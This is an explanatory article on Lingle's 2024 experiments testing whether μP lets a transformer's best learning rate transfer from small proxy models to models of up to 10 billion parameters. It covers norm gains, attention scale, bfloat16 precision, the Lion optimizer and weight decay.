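# Lingle's 2024 Tests of μP Learning-Rate Transfer in Transformers

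## Learning-rate transfer and what had not been tested before 2024

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting a neural network's starting weights and learning rates to its size, so that the best learning rate for a small network also suits a large one. In *A Large-Scale Exploration of µ-Transfer* (2024), Lucas Lingle, an independent researcher affiliated with the nonprofit EleutherAI, tested these rules on transformers with up to 10 billion weights. Transformers are the networks behind today's language models. Lingle posted the paper in April 2024 and retitled it *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* in February 2025. In revising it, he also softened his claim from "optimal" learning rates to "near-optimal" ones.

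### Learning rate, width and loss

Training adjusts a network's weights, also called parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, which measures how poor these predictions are, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For each weight, the training program computes a gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. An optimizer then moves all the weights a little in the directions that lower the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. If the rate is too low, training ends before the model has learned what it could, and if it is too high, the moves overshoot and the loss stalls or climbs.

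Validation loss is the same quantity computed on text held back from training. Lower is better, and small differences matter. A gap of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 1% in the probability that the model typically assigns to the right token.

A transformer's width, M, is the length of the vector that represents each token. Most of the weights are in matrices whose dimensions both grow in proportion to M, so a model four times as wide has about sixteen times as many weights.

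In the standard parametrization, each starting weight is a random number with variance one over the layer's input width, and every layer has the same learning rate. The best rate then changes as the model widens. When Lingle trained conventional transformers, the best rate was 2⁻⁶ at width 128, 2⁻⁷ at width 512 and 2⁻¹² at width 2048. At the narrowest model's best rate, the widest model ended with a validation loss of 7.247, compared with 2.574 at its own best rate. That is about as bad as guessing among 1,400 equally likely tokens instead of 13. Extrapolating from the two smaller models would not have helped much, since the best rate halved between the first two widths and then fell by a factor of 32.

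The direct way to find a good learning rate is a sweep, which means training the model at several rates and keeping the best. On a large model, each trial takes as much compute as the final training run. Compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so on the same text, one run of a 6.7-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as 168 runs of a 40-million-parameter model. Learning-rate transfer would avoid most of this computation. A developer sweeps the rate on a small proxy model and uses the best rate on the large target model without tuning it again. This is safe only if the best rate is the same, or nearly the same, for both models.

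### The parts of a transformer

μP treats the layers of a transformer differently, so it helps to know what they are.

- The embedding layer is a table with one row of M numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row of each token it reads.
- Attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. An attention head uses three matrices to turn the token vectors into queries, keys and values, each D numbers long, where D is the head width. It multiplies a query with the keys, scales the products by a constant (the attention scale, usually 1/√D), and uses the results to weight the values. A fourth matrix combines the heads' outputs.
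- Normalization layers, such as RMSNorm, bring a vector to a standard size before the next layer uses it. Many models then multiply it by trainable numbers, the norm gains.
- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, with two matrices and a nonlinear function between them. The vector is usually 4M numbers long in the middle.
- The unembedding layer turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores become probabilities.

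The attention and MLP matrices are the hidden layers.

### Deriving the μP rule for Adam

The relevant version of μP comes from *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which extended earlier rules for plain gradient descent to Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers. The central rule follows from how far one training step shifts a layer's output.

A hidden unit multiplies M inputs by M weights and adds up the products:

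y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

Normalization keeps each input at a size of about one. At the start the weights are random and unrelated to the inputs, so their products have mixed signs and largely cancel, and a sum of M of them grows only as √M. The standard parametrization already starts the weights at a size of 1/√M (a variance of 1/M), which gives an output of about one at any width.

Training brings in a different kind of sum. The gradient for weight w_j is g·x_j, where g is the rate at which the loss changes with y. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's own size, so it moves every weight by about the learning rate, η, whether the gradient is large or small. On the first step the move is −η times the sign of g·x_j. When the same input comes round again, the change in the output is

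Δy = −η · sign(g) · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_M|)

Every term in the bracket is positive because each weight has moved in the direction that matches its input. The terms therefore don't cancel, and the output shifts by about M times η. To keep the shift the same at every width, η has to fall as 1/M.

The argument also holds at later steps and for other inputs if those inputs still overlap substantially with the ones that produced the updates. If they were unrelated, the sum would again grow as √M, and a smaller reduction would be enough. Yang and colleagues assume that this overlap is typical in training, but *Weight Decay may matter more than µP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2026) has since challenged that assumption.

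The rule does not apply to the embedding layer because it is a lookup. Each token selects a single row, and each number in that row changes by about η per step. The layer's output is not a sum over M inputs, so its change does not grow with width and the learning rate can stay constant.

This contrast also explains why a wide model trains poorly with one learning rate for all layers. A rate low enough for the hidden layers barely changes the embeddings, but if the rate is raised to suit the embeddings, the hidden layers overshoot. In the longer version of *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues tracked the first few Adam steps under the standard parametrization. The changes in the output scores and query-key products grew with width, but the changes in the word embeddings did not. They also found that a standard transformer of width 8192 did worse than its μP counterpart, even after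 they tuned the standard model's learning rate.

Lingle's version of the rules has one number to tune, the base learning rate α. He fixed the proxy width at 128, so every layer uses α itself at that width.

| Weights | Variance at the start | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | α |
| Attention (all four matrices) | 1/M | α × 128/M |
| MLP, first matrix | 1/M | α × 128/M |
| MLP, second matrix | 0.25/M | α × 128/M |
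| Unembedding | 1/M² | α × 128/M |

The second MLP matrix has a smaller variance because each of its outputs is a sum over 4M inputs. The unembedding starts with an even smaller variance because its weights become aligned with the vectors they multiply, and weights of size 1/M keep the sum of M terms bounded even under full alignment.

Suppose the sweep on the proxy, which has width 128, gives α = 2⁻⁶. At width 2048 the factor 128/M is 1/16, so the hidden layers use a learning rate of 2⁻¹⁰. At width 8192 the factor is 1/64, so they use 2⁻¹². The embedding stays at 2⁻⁶ at every width. The shift in a hidden unit is roughly the width times the hidden-layer rate, which is 2 at all three widths. If the hidden layers had kept the proxy's rate of 2⁻⁶, the shift would have been 32 at width 2048 and 128 at width 8192.

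μP changes the attention scale for a similar reason. A query-key product is a sum of D terms, where D is the head dimension. These terms partly cancel at the start of training, which is why the usual scale is 1/√D, but queries and keys become correlated during training and the sum then grows in proportion to D. μP therefore uses a scale proportional to 1/D, and Lingle used exactly 1/D. He kept D at 128 in models of every width, so both 1/D and 1/√D are constant across his models and in theory satisfy μP's rules.

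None of this proves that the best learning rate stays the same across widths, because the derivation keeps the effect of a step constant, whereas the best rate depends on the whole course of training. Yang and colleagues argued that μP is the only parametrization of its type under which transfer should hold, because every layer keeps learning at a comparable pace as the network widens. Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP* (2025) later gave a formal proof for the much simpler case of linear networks, showing that the best rate approaches a nonzero constant as width grows under μP but approaches zero under the standard parametrization. The question is still open for networks in general, according to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), so the case for transfer in transformers rests on experiments. A proxy is useful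 only if its best learning rate is already near the large-width value while its loss is still far from the target's, and Yang and colleagues noted that they had no theoretical explanation for why the rate should settle so much sooner than the loss.

### What the 2021 experiments showed

Yang and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment, but only one, which swept the learning rate at many widths, located the best rate on the larger models. For transformers from width 128 to 8192, trained on the small Wikipedia dataset Wikitext-2, the best rate shifted with width under the standard parametrization and held steady under μP. Simple image classifiers between widths 256 and 8192 behaved similarly, with the best rate shifting by roughly a factor of ten under the standard parametrization. Even under μP, the best rate could move slightly as models grew, though usually with very little effect on the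 loss. Yang and colleagues recommended a minimum proxy width of around 256.

The other kind was a demonstration at scale. The largest target was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4096. The proxy had the same depth but a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters. The team trained it 467 times with randomly chosen settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. They varied six settings, including the learning rate, the size of the starting weights and several multipliers inside the network. Because the target was to train on 300 billion tokens, the whole search used only about 7% as much compute as the target's pretraining. The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run of the same-sized model with GPT-3's original settings. On a wide set of language tasks, it performed about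 as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

That was strong evidence that the procedure could produce a good large model with little tuning compute, but much weaker evidence about the large model's best learning rate. Finding the best rate requires training the model at several rates, and the team trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model to completion with only one transferred group of settings. A rate twice as high or half as high might have done better. Beating the baseline does not show that the transferred rate was optimal, because GPT-3's original settings may have been some way from the best.

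The comparison was also uneven. The transferred model trained in 32-bit arithmetic after repeated failures in 16-bit, while the baseline used 16-bit throughout, and the two used different learning-rate schedules. The 2022 version of *Tensor Programs V* adds that the new baseline mistakenly used a different method of encoding token positions. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between 1.98 and 2.03.

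Later users of μP did not run the missing tests. Lingle points to Cerebras-GPT, a family of models with up to 13 billion parameters whose developers applied μP only up to 2.7 billion. Other teams tuned models with μP and reported the results without sweeping the learning rate again at large scale. They had little reason to do so, since μP is meant to make that sweep unnecessary.

### Lingle's two questions

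Lingle set out to run the missing sweeps. The first question was whether the best base learning rate stays the same when the target model is very large. Earlier work had found "outlier features" in some open models at around 7 billion parameters, where a few positions in the token vectors take on values far larger than the rest. The derivation of μP treats the entries of a vector as broadly similar in size, so a few extreme entries could plausibly shift the optimum at a scale that small experiments never reach. In Lingle's largest test, which went from 2 million to 10 billion parameters, the best rate moved only slightly.

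Lingle also asked whether the best learning rate still transfers when a transformer includes techniques that developers commonly add. One is weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Yang and colleagues had listed the strength of weight decay among the settings that μP does not transfer, but they had not settled whether using it would also change the best learning rate. Another is MLP functions that multiply activations together, such as SwiGLU and squared ReLU. These can turn moderately large values into very large ones, and Yang and colleagues had warned that such functions might make narrow networks less reliable for predicting how wide ones behave. Lingle tested these choices one at a time on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, sweeping α again at each width.

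## Which design choices kept or broke transfer in models up to 1.2 billion parameters

In Lingle's baseline model, the best base learning rate α was 2⁻⁶ at every width, and ten of the changes he tested did not alter it. Norm gains, the usual attention scale, the Lion optimizer and weight decay each did, at least in the first round of runs. Apart from weight decay, which the next section covers, only norm gains clearly still altered it in his retests.

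### The baseline and the sweeps

Every model had 24 layers. The widths were 128, 512 and 2048, which gave 4.7 million to 1.2 billion parameters, excluding the embedding and unembedding layers. Each attention head had a width of 128, so the three models had 1, 4 and 16 heads per layer. The baseline had no norm gains and no biases (trainable constants that a layer adds to its output). It was trained with AdamW without weight decay, which is the same as Adam.

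Each model trained on about 33 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web text, in 125,000 steps of 262,144 tokens. The learning rate rose to its full value over the first 10,000 steps, then fell linearly to zero. The weights were 32-bit numbers. The activations and gradients used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same range but only two or three significant digits, and this choice of format mattered for the attention scale.

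For each feature, Lingle tried five values of α from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻², each four times the last, at all three widths. He ran each of the 15 combinations once, always with the same random seed. The baseline gave these validation losses:

| Width | α = 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.846 | 3.743 | 3.695 | 3.884 | 4.143 |
| 512 | 3.114 | 2.993 | 2.953 | 3.221 | 3.506 |
| 2048 | 2.711 | 2.553 | 2.511 | 2.563 | 3.244 |

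Tuning only the smallest model would have identified the best of the five learning rates for the largest model, which has about 256 times as many parameters. Using a quarter of that rate would have raised the largest model's loss by 0.042, and using four times that rate would have raised it by 0.052. The grid is coarse, though, so a twofold shift in the best learning rate could go unnoticed.

### Changes that left the best learning rate in place

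With each of these ten changes, 2⁻⁶ was still the best α at all three widths.

| Change to the baseline | Best loss at width 2048 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.511 |
| Biases in the linear layers | 2.529 |
| Query matrices that start at zero | 2.510 |
| Unembedding with the standard starting variance, 1/M | 2.509 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule instead of a linear one | 2.518 |
| Normalized embeddings | 2.512 |
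| SwiGLU in the MLP | 2.505 |
| Squared ReLU in the MLP | 2.482 |
| Multi-query attention, where all heads share keys and values | 2.521 |
| Batches four times larger, with α rescaled | 2.541 |
| Batches four times smaller, with α rescaled | 2.527 |

Neither SwiGLU nor squared ReLU moved the optimal learning rate. These results are the most reassuring, given the earlier warning that such functions might make narrow models a poor guide to wide ones. Squared ReLU also gave the lowest loss of any change at the largest width.

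*Tensor Programs V* recommended initializing the query matrix to zero to help transfer. With random initial queries, attention scores start at small random values, but in the limit of very wide heads they start at exactly zero. Initializing the queries to zero removes this difference between small and large models. In Lingle's runs, the best base learning rate α transferred with or without zero-initialized queries, and using them improved the loss by at most 0.004.

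The unembedding result suggests that learning-rate transfer does not require one of μP's rules. At width 2048, the standard variance makes the starting unembedding weights about 45 times as large as μP prescribes, yet the best α did not change and the loss barely changed. The margin for error in α shrank, however. At α = 2⁻², the largest model ended with a loss of 7.471, compared with 3.244 for the baseline. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson and colleagues cite other work from 2024 that found μP's special treatment of both the output layer and attention unnecessary for transfer.

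Lingle also tried dividing each hidden layer's learning rate by the layer's number of inputs instead of by the model's width relative to the proxy. This lowers the rate of the second MLP matrix, which has four times as many inputs as the other hidden matrices, to a quarter of theirs. The best α was still the same at all three widths. He also trained 96-layer models at widths 128 and 512, and the best α was 2⁻⁷ for both. He didn't test 2⁻⁶ in these models, so it's unclear whether the extra depth moved the optimum.

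Because one run per setting can mislead, Lingle later repeated the sweeps with three seeds, but only at width 128. All ten changes in the table kept their best α at 2⁻⁶. Near the optimum, the standard deviation between seeds was mostly below 0.01, so differences of a few thousandths, such as those for zero queries and the unembedding, are too small to interpret. The repeated sweeps can show whether a proxy's best α was due to chance, but the best α at widths 512 and 2048 still comes from single runs.

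### Norm gains

With norm gains gᵢ, RMSNorm turns each entry xᵢ of a vector into the following, where rms(x) is the vector's root-mean-square size:

yᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / rms(x)

Lingle tested vector gains, with one for each of the M entries, and scalar gains, with one for the whole vector. μP gives gains the same learning rate at every width because *Tensor Programs V* treats a gain as an input weight whose input is always 1. An Adam step changes gᵢ by about α. The normalized entry that gᵢ multiplies has a size of about one, so the output also changes by about α at any width. By this argument, gains should not break transfer.

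The best base learning rate, α, did not transfer across all widths when the models had trainable RMSNorm gains. With vector gains, the best α was 2⁻⁴ at widths 128 and 512 but 2⁻⁸ at width 2048, which is 16 times smaller. With scalar gains, it fell from 2⁻⁴ at the two smaller widths to 2⁻⁶ at the largest. A retest with three seeds confirmed that the width-128 proxy model did better at 2⁻⁴ than at 2⁻⁶. Its mean loss was 3.677 versus 3.689 with vector gains, and 3.679 versus 3.694 with scalar gains. These gaps are small but larger than the spread between seeds.

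The losses at width 128 also suggest why the optimal learning rate is hard to identify. As α rose sixteenfold, from 2⁻⁶ to 2⁻², the loss of the model with vector gains barely changed, going from 3.689 to 3.670 and then 3.681, while the baseline's loss climbed from 3.695 to 4.143. Gains let the small model train well at very high learning rates, so its best rate is a poor guide to what a large model can tolerate.

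Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) came to a similar conclusion with different models in *u-μP*, which presents a variant of μP for low-precision training. They first copied the setup of the 2021 experiments, which used a constant learning rate and many passes over a small dataset, and found strong transfer. When they switched to a more typical setup, with an architecture like that of Meta's Llama models and less than one pass over a larger dataset, the best learning rate changed with width. Removing the norm gains and changing the form of weight decay restored transfer. Testing the two fixes separately showed that removing the gains contributed most, because it narrowed the range of good learning rates. Blake and colleagues tell users to remove trainable parameters from normalization layers before applying their method.

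They also describe Lingle's result as showing that μP fails to transfer the learning rate when applied directly to a language model. This is true of his models with gains, but it is too broad, because the best learning rate did transfer in his baseline, which was also a language model.

Removing the gains has little downside. In these models, every RMSNorm layer is followed by a matrix whose weights can absorb the gains, so a model without them can compute all the same functions. At width 2048, the baseline without gains had a lower loss (2.511) than the models with vector gains (2.553) or a scalar gain (2.525). At width 128, however, both kinds of gain lowered the loss from 3.695 to 3.670, so a developer who tested only the small proxy model would have kept them.

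Other normalization designs can break transfer. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for nGPT, a transformer built around normalization, doesn't transfer in the model's original form but transfers almost perfectly after a change of parametrization.

### The attention scale

μP uses an attention scale of 1/D because queries and keys become correlated during training. If a query with 128 entries of size one aligns fully with its key, the scaled score is √128, or 11.3, with the usual 1/√D but only 1 with 1/D.

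In Lingle's models the head dimension D was the same at every width, a case that *Tensor Programs V* covers explicitly. Each head then separately applies a fixed attention function, which doesn't change as heads are added. Switching the attention scale from 1/D to 1/√D multiplies the scores by 11.3 at every width. That could make all the models better or worse, but it shouldn't make the best learning rate change with width.

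Scaling attention scores by 1/√D, where D is the width of each head, instead of μP's 1/D broke learning-rate transfer. The best base learning rate, α, was 2⁻⁸ at width 128 and 2⁻⁶ at widths 512 and 2048. The best loss was also higher than the baseline's at every width, by 0.063 at width 128 and 0.014 at width 2048. Narrower heads didn't restore transfer. With D = 32, the best α still moved from 2⁻⁸ at width 128 to 2⁻⁶ at width 512.

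The retests traced the problem to numerical precision. These are the mean losses over three seeds for the proxy with the 1/√D scale:

| Head width and arithmetic | α = 2⁻⁸ | α = 2⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| D = 128, bfloat16 | 3.756 | 3.893 |
| D = 128, float32 | 3.755 | 3.719 |
| D = 32, bfloat16 | 3.717 | 3.829 |
| D = 32, float32 | 3.716 | 3.685 |

When trained in float32, the proxy model had a best learning rate α of 2⁻⁶, the same as the larger models. Training in bfloat16 gave much worse results at 2⁻⁶, while the two formats performed the same at 2⁻⁸, so the proxy's best α in bfloat16 appeared to be 2⁻⁸.

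Rounding of the attention scores is a likely cause, although Lingle did not test its effect separately. In bfloat16, rounding can shift a number near 10 by up to 1/32 and a number near 100 by up to 1/4. Attention exponentiates its scores, so a shift of 1/4 changes a position's weight by as much as 28% before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Scores 11.3 times larger have correspondingly larger rounding errors, and high learning rates tend to increase scores further.

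This makes the failure much less of a problem for μP as a theory, since the prediction that a constant factor shouldn't matter held once the arithmetic was precise enough. The failure still matters in practice because developers routinely train in bfloat16. Lingle recommends a scale of 1/D or smaller when the proxy is small. His results suggest that training the proxy in float32 could also fix the problem, with little extra compute.

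### The Lion optimizer

Lion needs less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average per weight instead of two. It moves every weight up or down by exactly the learning rate, depending on the sign of an average of recent gradients, so the argument for lowering Adam's learning rate as 1/M applies directly to Lion too.

In the first runs, the best α was 2⁻¹⁰ for the width-128 proxy and 2⁻⁸ for the two larger models. The mismatch came from a single unlucky run of the proxy at 2⁻⁸, which had a loss of 3.736. The mean loss over three seeds was 3.693, below the 3.706 at 2⁻¹⁰, so the proxy's best α is also 2⁻⁸.

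Transfer is less clear with D = 32. In a single-seed comparison, the learning rate did transfer, with 2⁻⁸ best at both width 128 and width 512. But over three seeds at width 128, the mean loss was 3.674 at 2⁻¹⁰ and 3.688 at 2⁻⁸, with a standard deviation of 0.049 at 2⁻⁸. That spread is too large to tell from three runs which rate is better. The best rate could also be below 2⁻¹⁰, which was the lowest in the sweep.

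Lion's result doesn't hold for every alternative to Adam. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that for several optimizers that rescale gradients with whole matrices, including some versions of Shampoo, the best learning rate rose with width even under μP. Splitting the weight matrices into fixed-size blocks or normalizing the updates reduced this increase.

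### What the shifts cost

A shift in the best learning rate matters only as much as the loss it causes. The transfer penalty measures this directly, as the extra loss when the width-2048 model uses the proxy's best α instead of its own. Lingle does not report these penalties, but they follow from his table of single-seed losses:

| Change | Proxy's best α | Target's best α | Target's loss at the proxy's best α | Target's lowest loss | Transfer penalty |
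|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector gains | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁸ | 2.605 | 2.553 | 0.052 |
| Scalar gains | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁶ | 2.542 | 2.525 | 0.017 |
| Attention scale of 1/√D | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ | 2.555 | 2.525 | 0.030 |
| Lion | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁸ | 2.519 | 2.511 | 0.008 |

None of these penalties is severe, even where the best α moved by a factor of 16. The penalty for Lion is about the size of the noise between seeds at width 128, and it drops to zero with the retested proxy. The penalty for the attention scale also drops to zero if the proxy trains in float32. Only the penalty for gains remains, and Lingle ran no float32 test for them. Gains hurt the target by more than this penalty, because they also raised its lowest loss. A developer who kept vector gains and used the proxy's best α would have ended with a loss of 2.605, which is 0.094 above the baseline.

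### Comparison with the standard parametrization

The learning rate transferred far worse under the standard parametrization. Lingle swept its single learning rate in factors of two, a finer grid than he used for μP. At the proxy's best rate, the largest model diverged, with a loss of 7.247 against 2.574 at its own best rate. This transfer penalty of 4.673 is about 90 times the largest one under μP.

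Simple corrections would have avoided the divergence, but the loss would still have been higher than the best one. The width-512 model's best learning rate, 2⁻⁷, would have given a loss of 2.853 at width 2048. Dividing the proxy's rate of 2⁻⁶ by 16, to match the increase in width, gives a rate of 2⁻¹⁰ and a loss of 2.738, which is 0.164 above the best. That gap is more than three times the penalty for vector gains.

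μP also gave the better models when each had its own best learning rate. Its lead was about 0.01 at widths 128 and 512 and 0.063 at width 2048. Later work with other optimizers points the same way. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found that the standard parametrization again failed to transfer the best rate across widths when the optimizer combined AdamW with a version of Muon, a newer method. μP transferred it approximately and reached a lower loss as width increased. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* likewise found that μP consistently beat the standard parametrization at the transferred rate, even though μP's own optimum wasn't always stable.

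Lingle's comparison of μP with standard models doesn't show which of μP's rules made the difference. The standard models also had norm gains and the 1/√D attention scale, and each raised the loss at width 2048 when he added it separately to μP models. The best loss was 2.553 with vector norm gains and 2.525 with the attention scale, compared with 2.574 for the full standard setup. He suggested that the embedding layer's constant learning rate might also help. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* later investigated this possibility.

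## Weight decay and the test at 10 billion parameters

Under μP, standard weight decay makes the best base learning rate α rise with width, because the decay weakens along with the hidden layers' learning rate. In Lingle's test at 10 billion parameters, the best α only doubled, and not adjusting for this raised validation loss by 0.006. Kosson and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found a larger rise in other models. They argue that for most of training, transfer depends on the form of weight decay rather than on μP's learning-rate rule.

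### Two forms of weight decay

A constant, λ, sets the strength of weight decay. In standard weight decay, which PyTorch's version of AdamW uses, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the layer's learning rate. Independent weight decay multiplies the weight by 1 − λ instead, so the layer's learning rate doesn't affect the decay. Both forms still follow the learning-rate schedule during training.

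For a single model the choice hardly matters, since a change in λ converts one form into the other. Under μP the two forms diverge as the model widens. A hidden layer's learning rate is α × 128/M, so standard decay also falls as 1/M. With α = 2⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1, the values at the peak learning rate are:

| Width | Hidden learning rate | Shrinkage per step | 1/(ηλ), in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2⁻⁶ | 0.16% | 640 |
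| 2048 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.0098% | 10,240 |
| 8192 | 2⁻¹² | 0.0024% | 40,960 |

At width 8192, the decay is 64 times weaker than at width 128. Wang and Aitchison (2024) explain the last column in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*. They show that AdamW's weights behave like a moving average of recent updates, and that 1/(ηλ) is roughly the number of steps in that average. Standard decay under μP therefore makes a wide model average over many more training steps than its proxy. They found that μP's learning-rate rule breaks down as training goes on unless λ changes with width to compensate.

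### Lingle's ablation with standard decay

Lingle added standard decay to his 24-layer baseline at λ = 0.1, the strongest value in typical use. The validation losses were:

| Width | α = 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.760 | 3.679 | 3.694 | 3.741 | 4.011 |
| 512 | 3.057 | 2.963 | 2.957 | 3.139 | 3.373 |
| 2048 | 2.686 | 2.535 | 2.502 | 3.123 | 6.594 |

The best α was 2⁻⁸ at width 128 and 2⁻⁶ at both larger widths. Using the proxy's 2⁻⁸ at width 2048 gives a loss of 2.535 instead of 2.502, a transfer penalty of 0.033. Among the changes Lingle tested under μP, only vector gains had a larger penalty.

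The proxy's optimum does not appear to be due to chance. Over three seeds, its mean loss was 3.681 at 2⁻⁸ and 3.691 at 2⁻⁶, with standard deviations of 0.005 or less. The mismatch between widths 128 and 512 also appeared with heads of width 32. The optimum at width 512 is less certain because it rests on a loss difference of 0.006 between two single runs.

Compared with the baseline, weight decay mainly affected the small model. At α = 2⁻⁸ it lowered the loss by 0.064 at width 128 but by only 0.018 at width 2048, which is expected if the decay is 16 times weaker at the larger width. It hardly changed the small model's loss at α = 2⁻⁶, so that model's best α moved down to 2⁻⁸. The large model's best α did not change.

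This pattern suggested a workaround of tuning the proxy without decay and then turning decay on for the target. The target's hidden layers decay so slowly that a proxy with no decay may resemble them more closely than one with the same λ. In this ablation the workaround removes the penalty, because the best α for the proxy without decay is 2⁻⁶.

### His change of mind on independent decay

Independent decay would prevent the problem, but Lingle decided against it in the 2024 versions of the paper. He reported that independent decay made large models unstable, but not small ones, when he held λ fixed and varied α. Blake and colleagues nevertheless used it as one of their two fixes for Llama-style models. In a footnote, they seem to dispute his finding of instability, though the wording is ambiguous.

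In the 2025 revision, he added a sweep over both α and λ with independent decay:

| λ | Best α at width 128 | Best α at width 512 | Best α at width 2048 | Lowest loss at width 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁶ | 2.646 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁶ | 2.498 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁶ | 2.503 |

The best pair, α = 2⁻⁶ with λ = 10⁻⁴, was the same at all three widths. At each width it also gave a lower loss than standard decay at λ = 0.1, although the margin at width 2048 was only 0.004. The best α did not transfer at λ = 10⁻³, but using the proxy's best value, 2⁻⁴, would have raised the largest model's loss by only 0.001. Such strong decay was a poor choice at that width anyway.

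The sweep shows little sign of the earlier instability. At α = 2⁻⁴ and λ = 10⁻⁴, the largest model reached a loss of 2.528, compared with 3.123 under standard decay at the same α. But Lingle left out α = 2⁻², the highest rate in the other sweeps and the most likely to cause instability. In the revision, he suggests that future work use independent decay instead of his workaround. He did not try it at 10 billion parameters because sweeping λ as well would have required several times as much compute.

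### The run at 10 billion parameters

For the largest test, Lingle trained 12-layer models at widths 128, 512, 2048 and 8192, with about 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion parameters outside the embedding and unembedding layers. He combined zero-initialized queries with squared ReLU, two changes that had preserved transfer, and used standard weight decay at λ = 0.1. Each model trained on roughly 190 billion tokens, over 90,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each.

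He first tried 2⁻⁸, 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁴, and 2⁻⁶ was the best α at every size. He then filled in the values between them and added a proxy without decay:

| Parameters | λ | α = 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁷ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2M | 0 | 3.870 | 3.843 | 3.819 | 3.803 | 3.805 |
| 2M | 0.1 | 3.791 | 3.768 | 3.766 | 3.773 | 3.814 |
| 40M | 0.1 | 3.016 | 2.996 | 2.983 | 2.985 | 3.004 |
| 600M | 0.1 | 2.513 | 2.477 | 2.459 | 2.456 | 2.466 |
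| 10B | 0.1 | 2.238 | 2.190 | 2.167 | 2.161 | 2.169 |

On the finer grid, the best α rises from 2⁻⁶ in the two smaller models to 2⁻⁵ in the two larger ones. A developer who tuned the 2-million-parameter proxy with decay would have ended with a loss of 2.167 at 10 billion parameters instead of 2.161, a small increase given that the proxy is about 4,000 times smaller. Tuning the proxy without decay gives 2⁻⁵, which is also the target's best value, but the proxy's losses at 2⁻⁵ and 2⁻⁴ differ by only 0.002. A different seed could have reversed their order, and using 2⁻⁴ would have raised the target's loss by 0.008, slightly more than the 0.006 increase that the workaround was meant to prevent.

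The drift is also close to the noise, since each loss comes from one run and the gap of 0.006 is similar to the spread between seeds in the small 24-layer models. Still, the optimum moves upward with width here, as it did in the ablation, so the direction is probably real.

Outlier features did not visibly disrupt transfer, even at 10 billion parameters. However, Lingle did not report measuring them, and he cites work suggesting that the bfloat16 format he used may make them less common.

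The experiment does not test transfer from a short training run to a long one, because all four sizes trained on the same number of tokens. That was more than 90,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 19 for the largest, which is close to the ratio that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for a given compute budget. In practice, developers who want to save compute on a proxy model usually shorten its training as well. Results on weight decay suggest that the length of training matters. Wang and Aitchison found that the best λ should fall as the dataset grows, and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* reports that decay makes extrapolation less robust when tokens grow in proportion to parameters. The models also read only 256 tokens at a time, far fewer than language models in ordinary use.

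### Why the best rate drifts

Kosson and colleagues explain the drift using the relative update, which is the size of one step's change to a weight matrix divided by the size of the matrix. This is often more informative than the absolute change because, if a normalization layer follows the matrix, doubling all the weights leaves the normalized output unchanged but halves the effect of an update of a given size.

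The relative change in a layer's output depends on two factors:

relative output change = alignment ratio × relative weight update

The alignment ratio measures how closely the update lines up with the layer's inputs, relative to how closely the existing weights do. If the update lines up better, the layer's output changes by a larger fraction than its weights do.

In μP's derivation, the random starting weights line up with their inputs only by chance, while updates line up with them equally well at any width. The alignment ratio therefore grows as √M, so the relative update must be four times smaller at width 2048 than at width 128. μP's rule produces this reduction at the start of training because it divides the learning rate by 16, while the starting weights are only four times smaller.

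μP's assumption stopped holding early in training in LLaMA-style models. The alignment ratio fell to about 1 at both widths and was still close to 1 across the layers halfway through training. If the assumption had held, the ratio at width 2048 would have been about 45.

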